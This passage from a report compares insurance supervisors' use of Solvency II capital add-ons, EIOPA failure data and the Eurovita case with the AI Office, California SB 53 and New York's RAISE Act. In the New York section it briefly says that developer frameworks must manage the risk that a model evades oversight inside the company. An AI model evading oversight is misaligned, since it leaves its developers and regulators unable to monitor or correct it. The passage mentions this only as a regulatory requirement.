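| Solvency ratio before | 145% | 120% |
| Capital add-on | €25 million | €25 million |
| SCR after the add-on | €125 million | €125 million |
| Solvency ratio after | 116% | 96% |
| Own funds above or below the SCR | €20 million above | €5 million below |

The add-on brings no money into either company. The better-capitalised insurer can continue its business, but its owners can now take out at most €20 million without breaching the SCR, down from €45 million. The other insurer is in breach immediately, so the recovery deadlines described in the previous section begin.

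The second insurer was already short of capital before the add-on, but the incorrect SCR hid the shortfall. A supervisor may still be reluctant to set an add-on that causes a breach. EIOPA recognises that an add-on has a larger effect in such a case, but says its purpose is to correct the SCR, whatever the insurer's own funds. EIOPA also points out that insurers publish their solvency ratios, so without an add-on, outsiders would get a false picture even of a well-capitalised company.

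The example leaves out the risk margin, the part of technical provisions that reflects the cost of the capital another insurer would need if it took over the policies. A higher SCR increases the risk margin and so slightly reduces own funds, which would lower the 116% ratio a little further. Article 37 excludes governance add-ons from the risk margin calculation, perhaps because an insurer that took over the policies would not take over the management that caused the add-on.

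### From the decision to removal

EIOPA describes a procedure in which the supervisor first notifies the insurer and exchanges information with it. The supervisor may ask the insurer to calculate the capital add-on itself, to the supervisor's specifications. If the insurer belongs to an international group, the supervisor may also consult the other supervisors in the college.

The written decision states the amount, the reasons, the assumptions and the method, and sets a deadline for the insurer to correct the underlying problem. For the life insurer, the decision might explain the cyber scenario and give the company 18 months to replace its oldest systems.

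The supervisor must review each add-on at least once a year and remove it when the insurer has fixed the deficiencies that led to it. EIOPA does not want either side to wait for the yearly review. An insurer with an add-on for its internal model or governance should send progress reports, and one with an add-on to the standard formula should tell the supervisor if its risks change materially. If the life insurer finished its IT project in March, it could ask for an early review instead of holding the extra €25 million until December.

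Some insurers fix the problem behind an add-on quickly. EIOPA reported that two supervisors set add-ons for the first time in 2017, both for governance, and removed them before the end of the year. The prospect of keeping the higher capital requirement may have helped, although EIOPA doesn't describe what the insurers changed. Most other add-ons last longer. Of the 23 in 2017, 18 had already been in place in 2016. Add-ons are meant to be temporary, but an insurer whose unusual business does not change will continue to need the correction, and the law requires only a yearly review.

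### How often supervisors use add-ons

In 2018, supervisors had add-ons in place for 21 of the 2,819 insurers under Solvency II in the European Economic Area, or about 0.7%. Eighteen were for deviations from the standard formula, two for governance and one for a deviation from an internal model. Twelve of the 21 insurers were in the United Kingdom, and supervisors in 23 of the 31 countries set none.

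The UK's departure from the EU makes the totals hard to compare over time, so the table separates UK insurers from the rest. It combines the 2017 and 2018 reports with EIOPA's (2021) figures for the next two years, which exclude the UK.

| Year | UK insurers with an add-on | Other insurers with an add-on |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 15 | 5 |
| 2017 | 14 | 9 |
| 2018 | 12 | 9 |
| 2019 | Not included | 10 |
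| 2020 | Not included | 9 |

Outside the UK, supervisors' use of capital add-ons rose between 2016 and 2017 and then hardly changed. The published total fell from 21 in 2018 to 9 in 2020 because the 2020 figure leaves out the UK. The 2020 total slightly overstates how often supervisors used add-ons on active companies, because one Irish insurer in EIOPA's data was in liquidation from 2020 to 2022.

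EIOPA now publishes its yearly count of capital add-ons as a dashboard and a spreadsheet. The latest release in EIOPA's *Insurance statistics* covers 2017 to 2024. EIOPA counts a 2021 add-on once even though it had two grounds, the insurer's deviation from the standard formula and its serious governance weaknesses.

Supervisors can also set an add-on for a whole group, but they have done so in fewer cases. Three of the 304 groups had one in 2018, all in the UK. The figures for 2019 and 2020 exclude the UK, and no group in them had an add-on.

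The low number of add-ons is some reassurance to an insurer deciding how frank to be in its ORSA report. The earlier illustration assumed a 50% chance that a disclosed gap would lead to extra capital. The chance of a formal add-on is probably much lower, but EIOPA does not publish the share of insurers that receive one after reporting a significant deviation, which would settle the question. The supervisor may also ask for more capital informally.

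### The size of add-ons

The few add-ons that supervisors set are often large. In 2017 they ranged from 1% to 83% of the insurer's total SCR, and in 2018 from almost nothing to 80%. Among standard-formula insurers with an add-on in 2018, add-ons made up 32% of combined SCR. In 2020 add-ons made up 25% of the combined SCR of all insurers that had one, with individual insurers ranging from 1% to 86%.

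These percentages understate how much add-ons raise the requirement, because EIOPA divides the add-on by an SCR that already includes it. In the worked example, an add-on equal to 20% of the new SCR raised the old SCR by 25%. An insurer whose add-on is 80% of its total SCR has five times the requirement it would have under the standard formula alone, and at 86% it has about seven times.

EIOPA found the highest percentages in 2018 at specialised insurers whose catastrophe risks the standard formula does not capture. These insurers covered war-related losses or claims against drug manufacturers. A company that insures one such risk may pay almost nothing for many years and then face claims from a large share of its customers at once. EU lawmakers could not design a formula for thousands of ordinary insurers that would also fit this business, and a company with few past claims has little data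 for an internal model. This is probably the strongest case for add-ons, because the formula's error is large, easy to explain and hard to fix any other way.

One add-on in 2017 was more than €1 billion, two were between €100 million and €700 million, and others were below €100 million. Add-ons made up about 1% of the total SCR of all standard-formula insurers in 2018 and less than 0.1% in 2020. The UK's exit from the figures probably explains much of the fall, since the number of add-ons in the other countries stayed the same.

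### Why add-ons are rare

Capital add-ons may be rare because supervisors seldom need them. The standard formula may fit most insurers well enough, and others may reduce their risks or hold more capital after talking to their supervisor, which the statistics on add-ons would not show. Some supervisors told EIOPA in its 2017 survey that their insurers had plenty of capital, but that does not explain why add-ons are rare, because a well-capitalised insurer can still have the wrong SCR.

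In the 2018 survey, some supervisors admitted that they should have set add-ons to protect policyholders but had not because the process was too complex. EIOPA does not say how many supervisors or insurers this involved. This is still unusually direct evidence that complexity deterred add-ons, since supervisors have little reason to invent their own failures.

The legal test is one obstacle to imposing an add-on, because a supervisor that has shown a significant deviation must still explain why an internal model would not solve the problem, or why other measures would not improve governance in time. EIOPA suspects that words such as "exceptional" and "last resort" also discourage supervisors from imposing add-ons they consider necessary. These words give add-ons a bad reputation, so an insurer may resist one even if it could easily afford the capital.

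Supervisors also complained about the huge amount of data they need. For the coastal insurer, even 20 years of data might not be enough. A correlation of about 0.53 would raise its SCR by 10%, and one of about 0.68 would raise it by 15%. If 20 years of data on storm claims and local property values show a correlation of 0.75, a standard statistical method that assumes normally distributed data gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.90 for the true value. The correct add-on could then be anywhere from €8 million to €22 million, and the supervisor can't be sure that the deviation exceeds 10%. More years of data would narrow the range, but the climate and the insurer might have changed over the longer period.

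An insurer can use this uncertainty to challenge an add-on in court. Supervisors told EIOPA that a legal challenge could be long and complex, with no benefit for supervision. To defend an add-on of €17 million, a small authority might spend more on lawyers and experts than on all its other work on the insurer that year. It would also risk a judgment that makes future add-ons harder to impose. EIOPA gives no examples of such a lawsuit, so supervisors may overestimate the risk, but their fear of it can still affect their decisions.

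Lack of practice makes all this worse. In 2018 only seven of the 31 supervisors had a formal policy for setting and reviewing add-ons, and only three of those seven had any add-ons in place. Others considered the law or their internal handbooks clear enough. A supervisor that has never set an add-on has no earlier decision to copy and no staff who have defended one, so its first case takes much more work than later ones. The UK's large share of the 2018 total is consistent with this explanation, but it could also reflect London's many specialised insurers and reinsurers that do not fit the standard formula. The figures are not enough to separate the two explanations, because EIOPA does not report how many comparable insurers each country has.

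Supervisors can have good reason to drop a planned add-on. Three supervisors planned to set one in 2018 but did not. In one case, the deviation from the standard formula turned out to be insignificant. In another, the insurer faced a potentially huge tax claim, but the matter was resolved before the supervisor reached its decision. Setting an add-on immediately would have raised the insurer's capital requirement for a risk that soon disappeared.

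EIOPA concluded in 2019 that a simpler process would let supervisors make better use of add-ons. The 2025 revision of the directive did little to simplify the process. It added the ground for missed plans and reports, but kept "exceptional circumstances" and the conditions that supervisors had found difficult.

### Add-ons that insurers impose on themselves

Some supervisors and insurers avoid the procedure by agreeing on extra capital in their regular dialogue. The insurer then includes the amount in its calculations as a "self-imposed" capital add-on. EIOPA found five cases in 2017 and three in 2018, in two countries each year. It also dropped two Dutch group add-ons from the 2018 count because they had become self-imposed.

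EIOPA objects to these agreements because only a formal decision by the supervisor changes the SCR. Suppose the life insurer agrees to hold €125 million, but its legal SCR stays at €100 million. If its own funds later fall from €145 million to €120 million, it will have broken the agreement, but its legal ratio will still be 120%, so the deadlines that follow a breach of the SCR will not begin. With a formal add-on of €25 million, the same loss would bring the ratio to 96%, and the insurer would have to act.

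Informal agreements also make insurers harder to compare. If the life insurer holds the extra capital but publishes a ratio of 145%, its customers and investors will not know that the supervisor has doubts about the SCR. A competitor with the same risks and a formal add-on would publish 116%. Until the end of 2020, countries could let insurers keep add-ons out of their public reports. Since then, insurers have had to disclose the amount and a short justification.

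An insurer may also make its own SCR calculation more cautious without pressure from the supervisor. In its report on 2017, EIOPA welcomed the caution but not the name "self-imposed capital add-on". A year later it wrote that insurers should avoid this practice too. It still accepted that insurers may hold as much extra capital as they like, and said they should decide how much in the ORSA's assessment of overall solvency needs.

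EIOPA's objection is convincing when the supervisor could set a formal add-on with reasonable effort. It is weaker when the realistic alternative is to do nothing, as it was for the supervisors who admitted not setting add-ons they thought necessary. Policyholders are better off with an informal €25 million than with no add-on. An agreed minimum may also have more effect from 2027, because a ratio below the insurer's own limit is one of the draft triggers for a closer look. A supervisor that relies on such an agreement should at least ask the insurer to record the minimum in its ORSA report, so that a later board cannot overlook it.

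### The United Kingdom and EU banks

The UK kept Solvency II after leaving the EU and has since revised it. *SoP4/24* (2024), a statement of policy from the UK's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), sets out when the PRA expects to consider an add-on, how it expects to calculate one, and how it will monitor and remove it. The policy applies to all UK insurers under the regime, including the Lloyd's market.

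By contrast, EIOPA found in 2018 that only one of the 31 supervisors had published a formal policy. With a published method, an insurer can estimate its add-on before the supervisor proposes one, and the two sides can limit their argument to the facts of the case. But the insurer can also cite any departure from the policy against the supervisor in a dispute. It is unclear whether the UK still uses add-ons more than its neighbours, because EIOPA's current series leaves out UK insurers.

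EU banking supervisors add to capital requirements much more routinely than insurance supervisors do. After its regular review, the European Central Bank gives almost every large bank it supervises an individual Pillar 2 requirement to cover risks that the common minimum misses or underestimates. A bank's managers therefore expect an addition and mainly argue about its size, whereas an insurer's managers have reason to see one as a sign that their company is in trouble.

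## What insurer failures and outside reviews show about the process

Supervisors read ORSA reports partly so they can act before an insurer runs out of capital. It is hard to tell whether this works, because the reports are confidential and few insurers fail. Evidence comes from EIOPA's collection of past cases, public accounts of individual failures, and outside assessments of national supervisors.

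### EIOPA's database of failures and near misses

In 2014 EIOPA began to collect cases of insurers that had failed or nearly failed. Its *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2018) covers 180 cases from 31 European countries between 1999 and 2016. The insurers, most of them small, included 95 non-life insurers, 51 life insurers, 32 that sold both kinds of insurance, and two reinsurers. A second EIOPA report with the same title (2021) extends the collection to 219 cases up to 2020.

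EIOPA first asked each national supervisor to choose its five most "economically significant" cases since 2000, then ran yearly updates with the same limit. A country with hundreds of insurers could report no more cases in each round than a country with a few dozen, so the totals do not give a failure rate.

EIOPA counts an insurer as a failure if it was no longer viable, if its policyholders lost anything, or if it needed money from taxpayers or a guarantee scheme. A near miss is an insurer that recovered without any of this but would not have survived in its current form if the supervisor had not intervened. The first 180 cases consisted of 87 failures, 73 near misses and 20 cases still open.

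EIOPA's database counts 73 of 160 troubled insurers (46%) as near misses, but this doesn't establish that supervisors rescued them. EIOPA defines a near miss as a case where intervention helped, and the supervisor who intervened also judges what would have happened otherwise. The database also leaves out the best result an ORSA can have. If a board sees a bad stress test, buys reinsurance and the insurer never gets into difficulty, it is neither a failure nor a near miss.

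### Causes and warning signs

EIOPA let supervisors name up to five causes for each case. They most often named incompetent managers or staff, and weak governance and controls. When they had to pick the main cause, they also often chose technical provisions that were too low (27 of the 180 cases). Poor investment decisions and market losses mattered more for life insurers than for non-life insurers.

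These results support the idea behind Pillar 2, since a capital formula does not measure whether directors understand their business. However, EIOPA's list of possible causes has no entry for poor supervision, so a supervisor that missed warnings about a reckless board would record the case under management or governance.

Fraud was among the five most common key problems in failures, but supervisors did not name it as the key problem in any near miss. This may be because they discover fraud too late or because it leaves too little to rescue. An ORSA report is unlikely to help in either case if the people committing the fraud also approve the report.

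EIOPA also asked which signs had helped supervisors identify the trouble early, or could have with hindsight, but not which sign came first. Deteriorating capital was the most common sign by a wide margin, reported in 74 of the 95 non-life cases and 35 of the 51 life cases. Evidence of poor management was the second most common, followed by high expenses with low profits.

Supervisors also reported that many of these insurers had failed to carry out supervisory or regulatory requirements, a warning sign in 43 non-life and 14 life cases. Where the insurer had ignored a specific request, its supervisor had already found a problem and was having difficulty getting the company to fix it, which earlier detection alone would not have solved.

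EIOPA's list of signs does not include the ORSA, though it does include stress test results and breaches of the insurer's own risk limits, which supervisors reported rarely and mainly at larger companies. The omission is weak evidence about whether ORSA reports are useful, because most of the cases began before Solvency II took effect in 2016. Only about 15 of the first 180 began that year. Even if all 39 cases in the later extension began after that, only about a quarter of the full collection would fall under the current law.

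A sign that is common among troubled insurers can still be a poor predictor, because healthy insurers may show it too. Suppose that 1% of insurers get into serious trouble each year, and that 78% of them show deteriorating capital beforehand, as in EIOPA's non-life cases. If 10% of healthy insurers also show it, then among 1,000 insurers the sign would appear at about 8 troubled companies and 99 healthy ones. A supervisor who followed up every warning would find serious trouble in only 7% of cases. EIOPA has no data on healthy insurers that could replace the assumed 10%. It cites American studies with mixed results on whether capital ratios predict insolvency.

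### What supervisors did and what policyholders lost

In the 2021 report, EIOPA compared the measures that supervisors and insurers used before and during a crisis. The same five measures were the most common in both failures and near misses: a recovery plan, cash from shareholders, a shareholder commitment to support the company, higher technical provisions, and stronger governance and controls.

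EIOPA also calculated a "success rate" for individual measures, the share of completed cases using that measure that ended as near misses. It warns that supervisors may use some measures mainly in easy cases. Replacing a chief executive, by contrast, could look ineffective simply because supervisors do it only when a company is almost beyond help.

Policyholders suffered some kind of loss in 30% of the cases that went into resolution, the stage at which authorities wind up, sell or restructure a failed insurer. Taxpayers or guarantee schemes provided money in 33% of failures. In almost half of those, the money equalled at least a fifth of the insurer's total assets. Supervisors reported important gaps in their own powers or tools in 14% of resolution cases.

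### The failure of Eurovita

Eurovita, a medium-sized Italian life insurer, failed in 2023 after more than four years of interventions by IVASS, the Italian insurance supervisor. Its owner was a fund run by Cinven, a private equity firm. The timeline below follows the *Technical Note on Selected Issues in Insurance Supervision and Regulation* (2026), in which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reconstructed the case as part of a wider review of Italy's financial sector.

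| Date | Eurovita and Cinven | IVASS |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Cinven buys an Italian insurance group for €290 million, adds two insurers and merges them into Eurovita | Approves the purchase; later requires advance notice of certain dividends |
| June 2018 | Eurovita pays a dividend of €99.4 million without the required 60 days' notice; reports a solvency ratio of 200% | Decides to inspect |
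| Late 2018 to early 2019 | Prepares a plan to fix the weaknesses | Finds faults in the calculation of liabilities and the SCR, and weak board oversight; blocks dividends |
| June 2019 to February 2020 | Raises €115 million in subordinated loans, but ends 2019 below its 150% target | Has required a capital plan for any fall below 150% |
| 2020 | Ratio falls below 125%; Cinven provides no new capital; Eurovita takes on more Italian government bonds and illiquid securities | Demands an immediate capital injection; schedules another inspection |
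| 2021 | Ratio falls to 9% in a stress test; Eurovita objects that the test is too severe and takes no action | Includes Eurovita in EIOPA's stress test; begins the inspection in September |
| June 2022 | Has reported a ratio of 136% for the end of 2021; the corrected figure is 116% | Delivers the inspection report; demands enough core capital by September to reach 200% |
| September 2022 | Calculates that it needs €642 million; Cinven does not provide it; Eurovita breaches the SCR | Has the dividend block still in place |
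| October 2022 to January 2023 | Chief executive resigns; the holding company submits a recovery plan | Recommends the resignation; rejects the plan; appoints a provisional administrator on 31 January |

In February 2023 Cinven contributed €100 million, which was too little to end the breach. By then so many customers wanted to cash in their policies that Eurovita might have had to sell investments at a loss. IVASS suspended these withdrawals from 6 February until the end of October. Five large insurers and a group of banks then set up a new company to take over the policies, and Eurovita went into liquidation. Policyholders lost no money, but those who needed their savings had to wait almost nine months.

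IVASS later fined Eurovita, by then in liquidation, €8.28 million and a member of its board and investment committee €324,000, according to its *Dettaglio relativo alle prime 5 sanzioni pecuniarie* (2025). The IMF writes that Cinven paid a sanction of €8 million, which is probably the same fine. The Eurovita fine made up more than half of the €14.1 million in fines that IVASS imposed in 2024, a total that had doubled in a year according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *By Ivass penalties doubled to EUR 14 million in 2024* (2025).

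### What IVASS knew and what it could do

IVASS found serious weaknesses almost four years before Eurovita breached the SCR, but had more difficulty getting the company and its owner, Cinven, to act. IVASS had blocked dividends by February 2019, so the explicit power to restrict them, which applies from 2027, would have added little. Blocking dividends keeps money in an insurer but does not bring in more. Cinven also had a reason to want money out of Eurovita, because a company above it in the ownership chain owed banks €289 million.

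Objecting earlier to the 2018 dividend would have helped IVASS only to a limited extent, because the dividend was less than a sixth of the €642 million that Eurovita later needed to reach 200%. IVASS could have acted more forcefully by replacing the managers or taking control of the company sooner. The IMF asks whether IVASS should have removed directors before 2022, whether its demands in 2018 and 2019 were tough enough, and whether it should have attached more conditions to the earlier mergers.

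The IMF's account of Eurovita does not mention the ORSA, although Eurovita had to carry out ORSAs throughout this period. Their contents and IVASS's response are not public. The reports might have contained a clear warning that IVASS used to plan its inspections, or presented the company as sound.

The inspection shows how an ORSA could have misled its readers. Eurovita had declared its 2019 improvements complete, but it finished correcting its calculations only during the on-site inspection from September 2021 to February 2022. An ORSA based on the reported 136% would have started 20 percentage points too high. IVASS also found that Eurovita had significantly understated its risks in its disclosures to the supervisor. Comparing these documents would not have revealed the errors they shared.

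The 9% stress result was a different kind of evidence because IVASS had included Eurovita in a common test whose scenario the company did not choose. Eurovita objected that the scenario was too severe. That might have been a reasonable response to a single moderate shortfall, but it was less convincing when Eurovita had the worst result of any participant in the same test.

### The IMF's review of Italian supervision

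The IMF's team visited Rome in the autumn of 2025, spoke to supervisors, insurers, auditors and rating agencies, and looked at supervisory files. It used parts of the IAIS's international standards as a reference but did not grade Italy against them. It judged the prudential review process "highly advanced and comprehensive" and praised IVASS for concentrating its limited staff on the riskiest insurers.

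IVASS puts each insurer in a class from 1 to 4 based on its combined size and risk. In 2024, 26 insurers were in class 1, 31 in class 2, 26 in class 3 and none in class 4. For 2025, IVASS planned specific work on 29 insurers, including all 26 in class 3. Analysts also routinely read every insurer's ORSA report and accounts and monitored its solvency and investments. The IMF praised the process as a whole, so it is not clear how much the ORSA reports contributed.

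The review found more problems with staffing and inspections.

| Subject | What the IMF found |
|---|---|
| Prudential supervision staff | 68 people for 88 insurers and 24 groups |
| Inspection staff | 37 people, who also cover market conduct and money laundering |
| Turnover | 67 retirements expected within five years |
| Recruitment | No mid-career hiring except by secondment from the central bank |
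| Prudential inspections | 50 days on average in 2024, then three months to issue a report |
| Coverage | 34% of insurers due a prudential inspection between 2023 and 2025 |
| Longest gaps | 14 insurers without an inspection for ten years, if IVASS completes its 2025 plan |

At the rate in the table, IVASS would take almost nine years to inspect every insurer once for prudential purposes. Coverage is better than it looks, because the number of insurers with the longest gaps fell from 26 in 2020 to 14, and 12 of those 14 belong to groups. But IVASS had no maximum interval between inspections, even for the largest companies. In 2020 the IMF recommended that IVASS consider a minimum frequency, and it later found that the advice still applied.

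IVASS could speed up inspections without hiring anyone. Its inspectors usually identify the main findings halfway through, then spend the remaining weeks collecting evidence strong enough for a fine or a prosecution. IVASS completed 30 inspections in 2024, and only three or four a year lead to sanction proceedings. The IMF recommends collecting such evidence only where a sanction is likely, and having the analysts who read insurers' reports join inspections more often.

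If the inspectors who arrived at Eurovita in September 2021 had identified the main problems by December, IVASS could have issued its demands about six months earlier. Eurovita would then have had more time to find investors before rising interest rates led many Italian life insurance customers to cash in their policies. It might still have found none, since Cinven had already failed to respond to a demand for capital in 2020.

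Some obstacles were outside IVASS's control. The ministry took 43 days to approve IVASS's request to put Eurovita under extraordinary administration, a stronger form of outside control than the provisional administration already in place. The IMF repeated its 2020 recommendation that IVASS have the power to make that decision itself. It also wants the law to guarantee that supervisors' legal costs are covered from the start of any lawsuit over their work. Under current rules, IVASS reimburses staff only if the court finds them not liable. They can ask for an advance, but the risk of having to pay for a lawyer still gives them a personal reason to avoid decisions that might be contested.

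IVASS usually asks an insurer to accept an extra capital margin voluntarily before it considers a formal add-on. The IMF counted 15 such margins and only two formal add-ons as of 2024. These figures do not show whether the margins were large enough.

The IMF's judgements are credible because its team had access to staff and files that outsiders do not. But the team mainly assessed methods and resources, and did not test whether insurers with higher risk ratings later had more trouble. It also said it lacked time to investigate every decision in the Eurovita case, and recommended that IVASS commission an independent review going back to 2017. That review could settle whether the ORSA reports gave a useful warning, if the reviewers publish enough of the reports' contents.

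### Insurers that sell across borders

A supervisor may know least about the foreign insurers that sell in its market. Such insurers collected 13% of Italian premiums in 2024. When an insurer is licensed in another EU country, that country's supervisor oversees its capital and receives its ORSA report, even if most of the insurer's customers are Italian.

The IMF describes three serious cases, still open at the time of its review, in which cross-border insurers harmed Italian policyholders. The cases often involved expensive life insurance products with large upfront commissions for intermediaries. Supervisors also found weak reserving and too much reliance on expected future profits as capital. Cooperation between supervisors helped, but some home supervisors lacked commitment or did not understand the Italian market. EIOPA's 2021 report suggests that policyholders suffer losses more often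 in cross-border failures, although this is based on few cases.

EIOPA can bring the supervisors together, but national authorities remain responsible for day-to-day supervision (EIOPA, 2026). In 2025, EIOPA visited ten countries and took part in 33 supervisory colleges, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Makes Digital Resilience Part of Everyday Insurance Supervision*. Like EIOPA's peer reviews, this work gives national supervisors an outside view of their practice, but it does not let EIOPA overrule a home supervisor who is slow to act. The IMF has therefore suggested considering emergency powers for EIOPA to make binding decisions when policyholders are at risk.

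### The missing comparison

A low number of insurer failures is weak evidence that ORSA reviews work. If each of the 2,819 insurers under Solvency II in 2018 had held exactly its SCR, and the SCR had been correct, about 14 of them would have lost all their own funds in an average year. Insurers with more capital than the SCR are less likely to do so, so failures would probably be rare even if supervisors did not review ORSA reports.

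EIOPA credits Solvency II with helping to prevent failures, but also notes that markets were mostly favourable in its first years. The law introduced the ORSA together with new capital requirements, governance rules and reporting, so their effects are hard to separate. The small number of capital add-ons does not help to isolate the ORSA's effect either, because some supervisors admitted avoiding add-ons they thought necessary.

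Solvency II does not aim to prevent every failure, so a few failures do not prove that the process is useless. If supervisors persuade twenty insurers to cut their dividends or buy reinsurance and fail to persuade another, the public will probably hear only about the failure. Supervisors could publish anonymous figures on these changes and on cases where an ORSA report raised the concern but the insurer refused to act. These figures would be better evidence than a count of failures, though supervisors would still have to judge which changes the insurers would have made anyway.

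The two-year ORSA cycle for small and non-complex insurers may allow a better comparison from 2027. Researchers could compare non-life insurers just below the €100 million premium limit with similar companies just above it. The comparison would be imperfect because the smaller insurers will also get relief from other rules, and some of them will fail the other criteria or keep a yearly ORSA.

Failures would also be too rare for researchers to get a quick answer. Suppose a yearly ORSA halves an insurer's chance of serious trouble, from 1% to 0.5% a year. If researchers compared 200 insurers that do ORSAs with 200 that don't, after twelve years they would expect 12 cases in the first group and 24 in the second, a difference barely large enough to rule out chance. They could learn more and sooner from what insurers do after an ORSA, such as whether they change their dividends, reinsurance or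 growth plans, but supervisors would have to give them access to the confidential reports.

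## What AI regulators receive from developers and what they may do with it

An insurance supervisor who finds a weakness in an ORSA report can inspect the insurer, order changes, or add to its capital requirement. AI developers also give public authorities documents about the severe risks of their models, under laws much newer than Solvency II. California's law took effect in January 2026, the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The AI Office can order a developer to take a model off the market. New York's office can send a developer questions, but the state's law does not clearly require the developer to answer.

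### The EU's AI Office and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. The strictest ones apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

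The Act requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, but it does not require a regular risk report. That report comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security gives the AI Office two main documents, a framework and a Model Report. The framework describes how the developer assesses severe risks and decides which ones to accept. The Model Report applies the framework to one model and includes test results, safeguards and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and an update at least every six months for the developer's most capable models.

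The Model Report is probably the closest equivalent to an ORSA report in AI regulation. It contains the firm's own judgement of its risks, and the firm sends it for information, not for approval. Insurers have to submit an ORSA report, but signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but it can show this in another way, and the AI Office may have to request the evidence.

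Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes powers that the AI Office can use in sequence. It can first demand documents under Article 91, and a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may appoint outside experts to do this and require access to the model, including its source code.

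Under Article 93, the AI Office can then require the developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation. It can also restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market, a power that Compliance Hub lists for companies preparing for enforcement. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue, and if the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding. These steps resemble the ladder of intervention for insurers.

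The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit applies when turnover is above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. Fewer are available to read Model Reports, because the office also works on research and industrial policy and on other parts of the AI Act.

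The EU has delayed some of the Act's rules, but not these powers. An amending package, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

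### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments.

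The public documents do not cover everything, because developers also use models internally before releasing them. Large developers therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. All developers under the law must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

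The Office of Emergency Services normally coordinates California's response to earthquakes, wildfires and other disasters. SB 53 requires it to review the incident reports, but does not give it power to inspect a developer, order changes to a model or stop a release. The state's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a large developer breaks its own framework.

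### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final law. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

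The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole article with text close to California's and removed the general ban on unreasonably risky releases. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages the risk that a model will evade oversight inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must keep the unredacted text for five years.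 The Act does not expressly give the state's AI office a right to see that text.

Developers send the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk to the state's AI office in confidence, as in California. A New York developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule. Insurers usually file only one ORSA report a year, but the rules for those reports require much more detail. The Act requires only a summary of "any assessment" and doesn't prescribe its contents, so a two-page summary of a 200-page assessment might satisfy the law.

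New York's office must review incident reports, but Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* contains no similar duty for the quarterly summaries. The office may share them with other authorities and must consider whether the attorney general should see them. Each large developer must also name three people to receive the office's inquiries, so the office can ask why a summary omits a certain model. However, the article sets no deadline for a reply and no penalty for failing to reply.

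The office could partly close this gap through its own regulations. New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets it consider additional reporting requirements, including that developers provide more information after an incident and send their frameworks directly to the office. It is uncertain how far the office could go, because a rule about reporting would not obviously authorise an inspection or an order to change a model.

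A large developer also has to register before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. It files a disclosure statement with its identity, owners and contacts, renews this every two years and pays a share of the office's costs. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets the penalty for failing to file, or for not correcting false information, at $1,000 a day ($365,000 for a full year) plus any unpaid costs. Registration is much weaker than a licence, because the developer does not have to show that its models are safe and the article gives the office no power to cancel a registration on safety grounds.

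The attorney general enforces the main duties in court. Under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to send a required document, failing to report an incident and making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

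The developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own framework. Its published promises become legal requirements, at least until it changes them, whereas an insurer's own estimate of its capital needs does not. This gives the attorney general something specific to enforce, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less, since "we will consider outside testing" is harder to break than "we will commission outside tests before every release".

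### The reports and powers compared

The table shows the main differences between the three authorities. The EU entries include the reports that only developers who have signed the Code must submit.

| | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Risk reports sent | Framework and Model Reports | Summaries of internal-use risk | Summaries of internal-use risk |
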